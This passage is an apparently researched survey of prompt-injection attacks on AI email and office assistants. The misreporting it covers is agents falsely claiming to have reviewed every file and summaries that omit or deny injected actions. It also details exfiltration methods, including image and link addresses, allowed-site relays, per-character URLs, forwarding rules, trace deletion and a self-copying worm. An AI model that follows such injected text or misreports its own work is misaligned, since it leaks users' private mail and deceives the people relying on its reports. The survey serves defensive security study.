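Some businesses run agents that act on messages from strangers without waiting for an employee's request. Sharbat (2025), in *A Copilot Studio Story 2*, attacked a replica of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for making agents. The agent ran whenever an email arrived in a certain inbox. One hostile email made it send the attacker an internal file about customer accounts, and another made it send dozens of records from Salesforce, a customer database.

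Sharbat's employer, the security company Zenity, reported the flaw in February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, paid $8,000 and issued a fix in April. Zenity's tests suggested that the fix mainly filtered out injections, and Sharbat expected other wordings to get past it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) points out that Microsoft keeps records of what such agents do. An administrator would still have to find the one record of customer data going to an outsider among all the legitimate ones.

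In PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP*, the hostile text arrived through a web form instead. Agent Builder was then a week-old OpenAI product that let people without programming skills link several agents into a workflow. PromptArmor, a security company, built one for a sales team:

1. The first agent read the answers that potential customers had typed into a Google Form.
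2. The second collected recent customer records from Salesforce and passed them on with the form answers.
3. The third wrote to the potential customers by email.

PromptArmor filled in the form posing as a business partner finalising a deal under a confidentiality agreement. The third agent emailed the customer records to this partner.

In its written reasoning, the first agent identified the instruction as an attempt at manipulation and decided not to act on it. It also concluded that it could safely hand the text to the next agent, as its normal task required, and it did so word for word. When PromptArmor added OpenAI's optional filter in front of the third agent, the filter let the text through. This single demonstration doesn't establish a success rate, but it shows how a model can resist an injection and still pass it to another model that follows it.

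PromptArmor had left out human approval, which Agent Builder offered and OpenAI recommended. It argued that salespeople build such workflows to avoid approving every email, and said it had seen companies do this. OpenAI designed the Atlas agent to ask before sending an email. Even an exception for mail to the user's own address can be risky. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an assistant with that exception whose messages could leak data through images.

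The same pattern appeared in two more products in 2026. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes how text in a public form could make Salesforce's Agentforce email out sales records, and text in a SharePoint form could make a Microsoft agent email out customer data. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) credits both discoveries to the company Capsule Security. Microsoft and Salesforce have patched the flaws.

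### Changes that outlast the conversation

Forwarding Dana's mail once gives the stranger the mail that Dana has that morning. If the assistant had access to create a forwarding rule, the stranger would also receive later mail.

Human intruders have used forwarding rules for years. The American non-profit MITRE covers them in *Email Collection* (2020), an entry in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' methods. A group known as Star Blizzard used such rules to keep receiving a victim's mail after administrators had reset the stolen password. Another group, LAPSUS$, set an organisation-wide rule that sent all incoming and outgoing mail to an account the group had created. An intruder can also alter a rule so that Outlook and most administrators' tools do not display it.

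Other rules, often called filters, hide messages from the user. MITRE's *Hide Artifacts* (2021) reports that the group FIN4 created rules to delete messages containing words such as "hacked" or "malware", probably to stop victims from warning each other. Scattered Spider created rules in security staff's accounts to delete messages from security products. According to the security company Red Canary, intruders committing payroll fraud write to colleagues from the victim's account and create a rule that sends the replies to Junk, so the victim never learns of the conversation.

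An assistant with a calendar tool could also invite the stranger to a meeting and attach a contract to the invitation. In some products the invitation would not appear in Sent, so Dana might look for it in the wrong place. If the attachment were a link to a shared document, the stranger might also see later changes.

Given what the tools can do, an assistant could use the calendar route or create a forwarding rule. Wu and colleagues tested neither, because their five operations were displaying, searching, drafting, sending and deleting mail. Sharbat and PromptArmor demonstrated only assistants sending single messages.

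### Removing traces from the mailbox

An assistant needs a delete tool to remove both the stranger's message and the sent copy. Without one, it may still be able to mark the stranger's message as read, so that Dana is less likely to open it, or archive it, which moves it out of the inbox but keeps it in the mailbox. Deleting the sent copy takes more work than deleting the stranger's message because the assistant must first find the copy in Sent. If the assistant can only move messages to Trash, Dana could still find both there.

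Human intruders have done all this by hand or with malware. According to MITRE's *Indicator Removal* (2022), the group APT42 emptied victims' Sent folders and deleted notices about new logins. The malware LunarMail can set a message to be deleted as soon as it is sent, so it doesn't have to search the Sent folder for it afterward.

Deleting a sent message does not remove it from records outside the mailbox. Splunk's *O365 Email Send and Hard Delete Exfiltration Behavior* describes a way to find intruders who send a message to an outsider and permanently delete it within an hour. The method starts from the message trace, the mail server's list of deliveries, which still includes the message after the user's copy is gone. It should work equally well when an assistant sends and deletes the message, but only an administrator can run it. It would also raise more false alarms at a company whose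 assistants routinely delete the messages they send.

The evidence for what assistants have done is much thinner than for human intruders, as the table shows.

| Action | Tool needed | Evidence with assistants | Evidence with human intruders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send private mail | Search, send | Demonstrated by Wu and colleagues | Common |
| Create a forwarding rule | Mailbox settings | Not among the operations tested | Documented by MITRE |
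| Create a rule that hides mail | Mailbox settings | Not among the operations tested | Documented by MITRE |
| Delete chosen messages | Delete | Demonstrated by Wu and colleagues | Documented by MITRE |
| Steal mail, then delete the sent copy | Search, send, delete | Described by Willison in 2023 | Documented by MITRE |
| Mark a message as read | Change message status | Described by Dziemian and colleagues | Possible through a rule |

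Wu and colleagues showed that an email can make an assistant delete messages, but in their attacks the deletion was itself the harm. None of their four attack goals combined stealing data with deleting the evidence. Combining them requires no new ability, though each added step is another chance to fail. Of the 127 attacks that failed in their controlled test, the assistant completed only part of the plan in 16 and called the wrong tool or filled in the wrong details in nine.

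### What an assistant changes for an intruder

A human intruder must first get into the account, usually with a stolen password. A login from an unfamiliar place can trigger a warning, which is why APT42 had notices to delete. Dana's stranger never logs in, and the assistant uses a connection she approved, so there is no unfamiliar login to report. Changing her password would not keep the stranger out either, because the stranger never had it.

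The stranger, however, can't see inside the mailbox and has to write the injected instruction in advance, guessing what the mailbox contains and what the assistant can do. Someone with access to the account can adapt, for example by reading a colleague's worried reply and writing a rule to catch the next one. Sharbat needed an earlier round of emails, in which the agent disclosed the names of its files and tools, before asking for the data itself. In seven of the failed attacks in the test by Wu and colleagues, the assistant lacked the tool or permission that the attack required.

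A forwarding rule would remove much of this disadvantage. The stranger would need to fool the assistant only once, and could then read Dana's new mail and write a better second message. But defenders already know how to look for rules, and administrators can list every rule in an organisation. They can also block all forwarding to outside addresses, as Red Canary recommends. This works whoever created the rule, but it doesn't stop the assistant from sending an ordinary email.

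### An email that copies itself

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) showed that a stolen message could also carry the attack to its next victim. The attack, named Morris-II after the worm that spread across the early internet in 1988, worked on assistants that search old mail for material when they write new messages.

The attacker sends one email, which the first assistant stores with the rest of the mailbox. When the user later asks for help with a reply, the search may return the hostile email along with others. The model then writes the reply, adds private details from the other emails, and copies the hostile text into it. Once the reply goes out, the recipient's assistant stores it, and the process can start again. In simplified form, the attack needs a text *w* for which

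*G*(*a* ‖ *w* ‖ *b*) → *a*′ ‖ *w* ‖ *p* ‖ *b*′

*G* is the model, ‖ joins pieces of text, *a* and *b* are the harmless text around *w*, and *p* is the private data. The attack can continue because *w* appears in the output as well as the input.

This attack works even if the assistant can only write drafts, as long as the user sends them without reading to the end. The private data goes to whomever the user was writing to, who may not be the attacker. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the aim as embarrassing users or spreading spam, rather than collecting secrets.

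Researchers tested Morris-II only in a laboratory, on an assistant they had built themselves. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the test used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. About one in five of the emails the assistant wrote compromised a new assistant. A later version of the study, Cohen's *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2025), estimates that each compromised assistant would infect 20 more within one to three days.

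Cohen and colleagues also built a filter that detects output that resembles the input too closely. It caught every copy in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. Such a filter would not stop the stranger in Dana's case, whose instruction can work without copying itself.

*AgentWorm* (2026) criticises Morris-II for relying on a simplified assistant and for stopping once searches no longer return the hostile email. It demonstrates a more persistent attack on OpenClaw, a widely used system for running AI agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis* treats Morris-II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as evidence that one has spread through public email.

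### A mail tool that copied every message

In September 2025, a software package called postmark-mcp stole real users' mail without any injected instruction. The package let AI assistants send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Postmark was not involved. Someone had taken the company's name and, according to the security company Koi, its published code.

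The package worked properly for 15 versions. The next version, which ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates to September 17, contained one extra line of code that added a hidden recipient to every email. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, listed the package as malicious on September 26. The developer withdrew the package after Koi asked for an explanation, but this did not remove copies already installed.

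Nobody knows how much mail the package stole. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that about 300 organisations were using it, and from this estimated 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. ThaiCERT gives a total of about 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared. If that total is right, 1,500 a week cannot have been the usual rate, and many of the downloaded copies may never have been used.

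Training a model to resist injections would not have helped, because the package added the extra recipient after the model had made a correct request. If Dana had used this package to write to a customer, the assistant would have requested exactly the message she wanted, and the activity trace would have listed one correct call to the send tool. Koi advised users to look for the extra recipient in their mail logs.

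## Leaks through links, images and web requests

Removing the send tool from Dana's assistant would not make her mail safe. In early 2025, researchers found that one hostile message could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data as part of a web address, even though Copilot could not send email by itself.

### How an address carries data

A web address contains the name of a server, followed by text that tells the server what to return. When a browser requests the address, it sends that text to the server. Websites commonly log the addresses people request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. Whoever runs the server can therefore read any text added to the address, even if the page doesn't exist.

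The stranger would instruct Dana's assistant to find something private and write it into a web address on the stranger's server. When a person or program requests that address, the data goes to the server.

| Form | What starts the request | Where it runs | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Dana clicks it | Dana's browser | Dana, if she reads the address; her employer's network |
| Image | The program that displays the answer | Dana's browser or mail program | Her employer's network; Dana sees a broken or tiny image at most |
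| Fetched page | A tool call by the assistant | The provider's servers | The provider; Dana, if the activity trace lists the visit |

Links and images cause client-side leaks, because the user's own device sends the request. When the assistant fetches a page, the leak is server-side.

### Links

A link leaks data only if Dana clicks it. She has more reason to click it than a link in a stranger's email, because it appears in her assistant's answer to her question. Harmless-looking text can hide the link's long address.

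Copilot had a filter that removed links to outside sites from its answers. EchoLeak, an attack that researchers at the company Aim Security developed in January 2025, got past it. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analyse the attack from published accounts and did not reproduce it. It had several preconditions:

- The victim's employer used Copilot, which could read the victim's mail and files.
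- The hostile email got through the spam filter.
- The victim later asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve that email.
- The other text in Copilot's context included something worth stealing.

To make the email more likely to be retrieved, Aim filled it with passages on subjects that employees often ask about, such as leave, and put the instruction beside each one (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). The email never mentioned an AI, which helped it get past Microsoft's injection classifier.

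Copilot's link filter recognised the usual notation for links but not a less common one, so the answer could contain a working link with private data in its address. In this version of the attack, the data leaked only if the user clicked the link.

Messaging programs that preview links, such as Telegram and Slack, can leak data without a click, because they make the same kind of request to produce a preview as they would to open the link. PromptArmor warns that when people use an assistant through such a program, the data can leak as soon as the assistant replies.

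### Images and content security policies

Many assistants write their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation that the interface turns into headings, links and images. An image in Markdown is mostly a web address, which the browser requests as soon as it displays the answer.

This kind of leak predates most mail assistants. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes how its author reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. Microsoft fixed it in Bing Chat that May with a content security policy. OpenAI added a first check to ChatGPT in December but left it out of the macOS and iOS apps, and the author later found ways around it. Researchers have since found dozens of similar flaws in other AI products.

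A content security policy is a set of rules that a website sends to the browser along with a page. The rules list the sites from which the page may load images and other material, and the browser blocks everything else. Because the browser enforces the policy, it still applies when the model follows an injected instruction. However, data can still leak through an allowed site if an attacker can use that site to collect it, and a rule about images has no effect on links that the user clicks.

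Aim's researchers turned their link into an image, again using a notation that Copilot's filter missed. Copilot's policy blocked images from unknown servers but allowed them from Microsoft Teams, which had a service that fetched content from other addresses. The image address therefore pointed to Teams and contained a second address, on the attacker's server, that included the stolen data. The user no longer had to click anything and would have seen what looked like a broken image.

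Accounts of the last step differ. Willison calls the Teams service an open redirect, which sends the browser on to another site. Reddy and Gujral describe a Microsoft server that fetched the attacker's address itself. This affects who could have noticed the leak. After a redirect, the user's browser contacts the attacker's server, and the employer's network could record that request. If Microsoft's server makes the request, the employer sees only traffic to Microsoft.

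Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft, which finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft disclosed the flaw on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711 and said that nobody had exploited it. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. The score measures how serious a successful attack would be and how easily someone could carry it out, not how often attacks succeed.

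Reddy and Gujral also rate eight defences against each step of the attack. They expect a strict content security policy to stop the automatic leak, but not the marking of outside text as untrusted. They ran no experiments, so these ratings are predictions. Copilot already had a content security policy, but the attack succeeded because that policy allowed a site it should have blocked.

### Allowed sites that accept data from anyone

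PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a case very close to Dana's. A user asked the assistant in Superhuman, an email program, to summarise the last hour's mail, which included an unopened message with an injected instruction. The assistant copied the contents of the other messages into an image address, which the browser then requested. PromptArmor obtained the full text of several emails in one answer and parts of more than 40 in another test. The test that reached more emails probably got only parts of them because the length of an address is limited.

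Superhuman's content security policy would have blocked PromptArmor's own server, but it allowed Google's documents site, which also hosts Google Forms. The owner of a form can create an address that submits an answer as soon as someone opens it. The assistant put the stolen mail into such an address, and when the browser tried to load the address as a picture, it submitted the mail to PromptArmor's form.

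The browser's network log showed the request, including the text of the emails, so a technically skilled user could have found it. An employer's network monitor would have recorded another request to Google, which few offices would find suspicious.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on Friday, December 5, 2025. Superhuman disabled the affected features the following Monday and released its first patch a day later. It issued the last fixes on January 11, 2026, after PromptArmor reported further problems. A sister product, Superhuman Go, had a similar flaw that attackers could exploit without an allowed site. A hostile passage on a review website made the assistant load a one-pixel image from PromptArmor's server. The image's address contained financial figures from the user's email.

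A few months later the same method worked on another company's product, OpenAI's Codex. Codex is a programming agent that an update named Codex for Everything extended to office work. In PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*, a user asked Codex to sort through some email. A hostile message made it display an image whose address submitted the complete contents of other emails to a Google Form. Codex did not show the user the emails while it reviewed them. PromptArmor reported the flaw on April 21, 2026 and published it on May 21, and OpenAI has fixed it.

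Microsoft's own search engine could also pass data on. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 15, 2026) describes an attack on the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft site, so the attack was not zero-click, but it did not need a hostile email in the mailbox. The link's address contained the attacker's instruction, which Copilot carried out as if the victim had typed it. Copilot then searched the mailbox and put the result into an image address.

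Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. Because the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, the browser requested the image before the safeguard ran. The content security policy allowed requests to Bing, and Bing's image search fetches pictures from any address a user gives it, so Bing's servers delivered the data to the attacker.

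In Varonis's detailed example, the attack extracts the title of one email, which can be enough for an attacker if the title contains a login code. Varonis also lists salary data, meeting notes and acquisition plans as at risk. This follows from what Copilot can read, but the published steps do not show anyone extracting such files. Microsoft fixed the flaw, tracked as CVE-2026-42824, and rated it critical, although The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* gives its base severity score as only 6.5.

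On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, the research team of the security company Cato Networks. All three attacks were zero-click and began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary request. The data left through an image address in one attack, a link to a saved file in another and code in the third, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft's documentation described an isolated environment that blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed.

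Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that the image route again went through Bing, less than six months after Varonis published SearchLeak. According to Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026), Cato's team had exposed a similar flaw a year earlier and concluded that "too little progress has been made".

| Attack | Allowed site that passed on the data | How the data reached the attacker | Fixed |
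|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft Teams | Teams fetched or redirected to another address | May 2025 |
| Superhuman | Google Forms | The attacker's form stored it | December 2025 to January 2026 |
| Codex | Google Forms | The attacker's form stored it | 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Bing | Bing fetched another address | By June 2026 |
| ReLeak, image route | Bing | Bing forwarded it | Between September and November 2026 |

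In each case the developer had allowed a site because a reputable company ran it, but such a site can still leak data if an outsider can read what users send there. For example, anyone can create a Google Form and read the responses. Bing and Teams contacted an address the attacker chose, so the attacker did not need them to store the data. OpenAI adds that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so checking only the first site can miss the real destination.

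Developers can remove such sites from the list, as Varonis recommends for any site that fetches addresses on request. This is hard because a large company runs many services under one name. A developer who wants to display pictures from Google's documents site may not think of the forms it also hosts, and the owner of an allowed site can add a new service at any time. Reddy and Gujral suggest loading images only through the developer's own server, which would accept only addresses signed by the developer's software and would therefore reject any that a manipulated model made up.

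The evidence for these leaks comes mostly from companies that sell protection against them. Their researchers worked with accounts they controlled, chose the user's request, and could revise the hostile text until it worked. They showed that each product could leak data, and the fixes made by the products' vendors support this. They did not measure how often an outside attacker would succeed against users who ask different questions, and they had little reason to publish failed attempts.

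### Pages fetched from the provider's servers

Many assistants can open web pages to answer a question. The request then comes from the provider's servers rather than the user's browser.

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that gathers material for a report. It can browse the web and, if the user allows it, read Gmail. In Radware's *ShadowLeak*, a user who had allowed Gmail access asked Deep Research to research the day's mail. One message, apparently about a company restructuring, contained instructions to find an employee's name and address in another email and look the person up on a personnel website. The website belonged to the attacker, and the agent put the employee's details into the URL it opened.

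At first, the agent refused to send personal data to an outside address, even when the email claimed that the user had asked for this. Sometimes it treated the address as suspicious and searched the web for it instead of opening it. Reading parts of the agent's reasoning helped the researchers identify the tool that opened pages and revise the email.

Radware's researchers overcame the last obstacle by having the agent encode the data first, on the pretext of protecting it. According to Radware, the software behind the model then received only a string of characters that looked harmless. Radware reports that the final version succeeded every time, but does not give the number of tests. The result shows that the attack was reliable in one prepared mailbox, after considerable work.

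An employer could not have seen this leak on its network. The employee's computer exchanges data only with ChatGPT, as it would for any other report. The agent sends its request to the attacker's server from OpenAI's data centre, so the request bypasses the employer's web filter, the security software on the computer and the browser's content security policy. Radware also found no limit on which sites the agent could contact, whereas ChatGPT already restricted the sites from which it would display images.

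Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on September 3, and Radware (2025) announced it publicly on September 18. Radware argues that server-side leaks are harder to prevent than client-side ones. This is true for an employer, but the provider is in a better position because it can check every request as it passes through its systems.

PromptArmor also found a server-side leak in Superhuman. The assistant could open any web address to look up current information, so an injected instruction could make it open an address with text from private mail in it. This attack did not need Google Forms or any other allowed site.

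Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a similar leak in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. The victim again had to click a link that contained an instruction. Copilot then read the victim's connected Gmail account and asked for a summary of a web page whose address contained the stolen text. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. Varonis notes that the request looked like Copilot's usual web traffic. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fix on August 18, 2026.

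Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay measured this kind of leak under controlled conditions in *Silent Egress* (2026). They asked an assistant to summarise web pages that contained injected instructions. The assistant used Qwen2.5, a small open model with seven billion parameters, and could make web requests. It sent a request to the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%), and in none of the 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the data left only through the request and the final answer looked harmless.

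The researchers deliberately made the attack easy. The secret was already in the model's context, and the standing instructions explained little more than how to call the tool. The 88.1% figure is therefore weak evidence about commercial mail assistants. The harmless answers are more informative, because they show that checking only the answer can miss a leak.

In some runs the instruction asked the assistant to split the secret into four pieces and send each in a separate request. Splitting made the requests harder to recognise but was more complicated, and the share of runs in which any request reached the attacker fell from at least 97% to between 60% and 90%, depending on the set-up. Lan and colleagues also report how often part of the secret appeared in the first request and in the first three. Their figure for the first three is lower, which is impossible under their definition, so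 the two figures are not reliable evidence of how well the pieces would evade inspection.

They then tried several defences, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which data reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | 100% |
| A warning in the standing instructions | 67% |
| Both of these | 57% |
| A list of four allowed sites | 0% |

The list of allowed sites worked because software applied it after the model had made its request. The attacker's server in this test was not on the list, but Lan and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers could go through a redirect or a compromised site on the list. Their result agrees with the Superhuman and Copilot cases, in which a list blocked requests to unknown servers until researchers found an allowed site that would pass on the data.

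### Checking the whole address

A stricter rule applies to the whole address, not just the site. After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering the addresses it found, so the model could no longer add private data to one. *ZombieAgent* describes how Radware got around this. Its hostile email contained a ready-made address for each letter and digit, with instructions to open them in the order that spelled out the secret. ChatGPT did not change any address, but the attacker could reconstruct the data from the sequence of visits.

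This works because choosing between addresses also conveys information. If an attacker prepares *N* addresses and the assistant makes *k* requests, the amount of information that can leave is at most

*I* = *k* log₂ *N* bits

With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, each request leaks one character, or about 5.2 bits. A long contract would take thousands of requests, but six are enough for a six-digit login code. Radware reported the attack on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16.

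In January 2026 OpenAI described a further check, which uses an index of web addresses that a crawler has found on the public web without access to anyone's conversations. If the exact address is in the index, ChatGPT can open it automatically. If not, the software prompts the agent to try another site or warns the user. An address that an assistant has just created from private mail would not normally be in the index, even if the site is well known.

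According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the company also tries to detect when its software is about to send out information from the conversation. The software then blocks the request or shows the user exactly what it would send and asks for confirmation. This defense covers Deep Research, the mode that ShadowLeak attacked. A confirmation could help Dana if she reads it.

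Even if an assistant can open only indexed addresses, its choice of address can still leak information. According to Embrace The Red, an attacker with a large website may already have 36 pages in OpenAI's index, one for each letter and digit. Embrace The Red suggests preventing the assistant from opening the same address twice in a session, which would make it harder to spell out repeated letters. An attacker with more pages could partly get around this limit. With 10,000 indexed pages, a single request conveys about 13.3 bits, enough for a four-digit code.

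Embrace The Red also predicted a simpler problem, that some of OpenAI's developers might not know about the check or might not build it into their products. The attack on Codex became public a few months later. The address of the Google Form contained private emails, so the crawler could hardly have seen it before, yet Codex loaded it as an image. PromptArmor does not explain why, but a product without the check would have done the same.

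OpenAI has since added an optional Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT, which limits outgoing requests more strictly. The mode does not prevent injected instructions from reaching the model or affecting its answers. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomes it because it does not rely on a model's judgement. He infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

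## How summaries are made to hide what the assistant did

After leaking private mail, an assistant still has to answer its user. Dana asked for a summary of twelve messages, and that summary may be the only account she reads of what the assistant did. It may omit the leak simply because summaries leave things out, or because the stranger also told the assistant what to write.

### Omissions without an instruction to hide

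A summary reduces many messages to a few lines, so the assistant has to leave things out. A summary that covers a delivery date, a meeting and a customer's complaint fully answers Dana's request about her mail. She didn't ask about the assistant's own work, so it would not normally list the searches it ran or the messages it opened, and it can leave out a message it sent for the same reason.

Agents also misreport their own work when there is no attacker. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to explain what their review had covered. The researchers compared each report with the recorded tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not looked at every file, even though looking at a single line of a file was enough to count. In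 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap.

These agents reviewed files rather than mail, and they exaggerated their work, whereas Dana's assistant would omit some of its work. The result still matters for mail because the agents exaggerated even though their own tool calls were in context and the user had asked about the scope of the review. *MCAIR* (2026) treats such failures as a mismatch between the final report and the recorded steps, not as evidence of intentional deception. An omission from Dana's summary would also not prove intent to deceive.

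Whether an injected action appears in the answer seems to depend partly on what the agent does next. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, examined 2,087 successful attacks on agents that showed the user only their final text. They called an attack covert if that text contained no trace of it, and overt if the user could have noticed it there. Every success is one or the other, so

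attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

In 70.92% of the overt cases, the agent stopped as soon as it finished the injected task. In 67.70% of the covert cases, it returned to the user's task before answering. Lee and colleagues conclude that the final answer tends to describe whatever the agent did last.

About three in ten cases of each kind did not fit this pattern, so the order of the steps is not the only factor. But an experiment supports the explanation. The researchers changed existing attacks to make agents more likely to resume the user's task afterwards. With one attack on Llama 3.3 70B, the overall success rate rose only from 32% to 38%, but the share of successful attacks that the agent did not mention rose from 8% to 70%. The four models they tested are now old, and the results may not apply to agents that show their work as they go.

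If the explanation is right, asking for a summary makes the assistant more likely to leave out what it did. Whatever the stranger's instruction makes it do while it reads, it still has to finish by writing about the mail.

### Hiding the action and hiding the source

A stranger can include instructions about what the assistant should say in its summary, rather than rely on it to leave out what it did. A summary hides the action if it omits or denies something the assistant did. It hides the source if it mentions the action but not that a stranger's text caused it.

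If the summary hides the action, Dana has no reason to check her Sent folder. If it hides only the source of the instruction, she knows that contracts have left the company and can warn the people concerned. But she may still assume the assistant sent them routinely or by mistake, and leave the stranger's message where the assistant will read it again.

The table shows five ways to mislead her, with invented examples.

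| Form | Dana's summary | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the action | It covers all twelve messages and describes the stranger's as a question about prices | The action |
| Leaving out the message | It covers eleven messages and adds that the assistant sent three contracts to an outside address | The source |
| Reciting a supplied reply | "Nothing needs your attention this morning." | The action and the source |
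| Giving a false reason | "I sent three contracts to the outside archive, as company policy requires." | The source |
| Denying the action | Dana asks whether the assistant sent anything, and it answers, "No, I only read your mail." | The action |

The model can hide an action most easily by leaving it out of the summary. Every sentence can still be true, so Dana could check each one against her mail without finding an error.

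If the summary leaves out the attacker's message, the user could notice that her mail program shows twelve new messages while the summary covers only eleven. Deleting the message would remove this clue. An attacker can also combine the two omissions, so that the summary mentions neither what the assistant sent nor the message that caused it.

An attacker who supplies the reply does not have to rely on the model's wording, but must write the reply without knowing what Dana will ask or what else is in her inbox. For example, "Nothing needs your attention" would look odd if she was expecting an urgent contract that morning.

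A false explanation of the assistant's actions can come from the model or the attacker. Dziemian and colleagues warned that a compromised model may invent one. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the attacker's email described the theft as a repair to a faulty mailbox. An assistant that accepted this story could repeat it to its user as fact.

The assistant has to contradict the tool calls in its own context to deny the action. It also usually denies the action only when the user asks about it, and Dana is unlikely to ask if the summary looks normal.

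### A harmless answer about a free time slot

A test on Gemini, Google's assistant, shows how a supplied reply can work. The security company Miggo published the test on January 19, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). The attack put an instruction in the description of a calendar invitation. Gemini reads the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of events to answer questions about a user's schedule, according to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026).

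Nothing happened until the user asked an ordinary question, such as whether they were free on Saturday. Gemini then did three things:

1. It summarised the user's meetings for a particular day, including private ones.
2. It created a new calendar event and put the summary in the description.
3. It told the user that the time slot was free.

Android Authority describes the reply as perfectly harmless. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that Miggo could read the new event from the attacker's side, and that the instruction included the harmless reply to hide the rest. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

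If the user was free at that time, the answer was correct, and checking it against the calendar would only have increased the user's trust in it. The concealment was incomplete, because the new event stayed in the calendar with the stolen summary inside. A user who found the event could have seen what had leaked, but not necessarily which invitation had caused the leak. The published accounts do not report how often the attack worked.

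### Shortwave and the phishing message

Shortwave is an email program that adds an AI assistant to a Gmail account. In *Vulnerability Disclosure*, Heinzelmann and Port describe attacking it for the security company ERNW, which published the results on September 2, 2025. Each attack needed only one email that Google did not classify as spam. Several well-known injection techniques failed, but a plainly worded request to the assistant succeeded.

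In one test of Shortwave's assistant, a phishing email contained hidden instructions to defend the email as genuine if the user asked about it, and to stand by that answer if the user asked again. The assistant argued that the email was legitimate and displayed the email's links as though they led to Shortwave's website. The hidden instructions also said not to mention the injected sentences, and the summary left them out.

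The assistant had sent nothing in this test, so it had no action to hide, but it showed the user a verdict without disclosing that the sender had dictated it. If Dana were suspicious of a message and sensibly asked her assistant for a second opinion, it would present the sender's opinion as its own.

Other tests used Shortwave's memory feature, which lets the assistant save notes that the software adds to later conversations. One email made the assistant save a note to recommend ERNW's security conference in every answer. Another made it save a note to open a page on the researchers' server at the start of each conversation. The researchers could then change the assistant's instructions by editing the page, without sending more email.

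Shortwave did not let the assistant open web pages while it was summarising an email. The saved note was not blocked by this restriction because it took effect in a later conversation, when the assistant could open them. Restricting tools while the assistant reads mail therefore offers little protection if it can save an instruction from the mail and follow it later.

Heinzelmann and Port also attacked two built-in commands, one for finding urgent mail and one for organising the inbox. Both commands passed many messages to the model at once, so the hostile email only had to be in the inbox, and the user never had to open it.

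The same attack text did not always produce the same result, and Heinzelmann and Port give no success rates. Shortwave's web tool was off by default and asked for confirmation before it opened a page. Users could turn off the confirmation, and the researchers thought it very likely that many would enable the tool and turn the confirmation off, but they had no figures.

ERNW reported the problems on July 22, 2025, and Shortwave confirmed them promptly. Shortwave began showing the user exactly what the assistant saves to memory. Clicking a link now opens a warning with the full address. The company also expanded the model's standing instructions to include a caution about hidden instructions, and it restricted the web tool to paying customers. ERNW did not retest the web tool.

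### Two emails with different summaries

An injected instruction can also make the summary of the hostile message false. In August 2026 the security company Forcepoint compared the summaries of two emails that looked the same to the recipient apart from extra blank space. Gibney describes the comparison in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*. The test used an Outlook add-in and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. One email was clean, and the other had 537 visible characters and 472 hidden ones. The hidden text contained false details and an instruction not to mention them.

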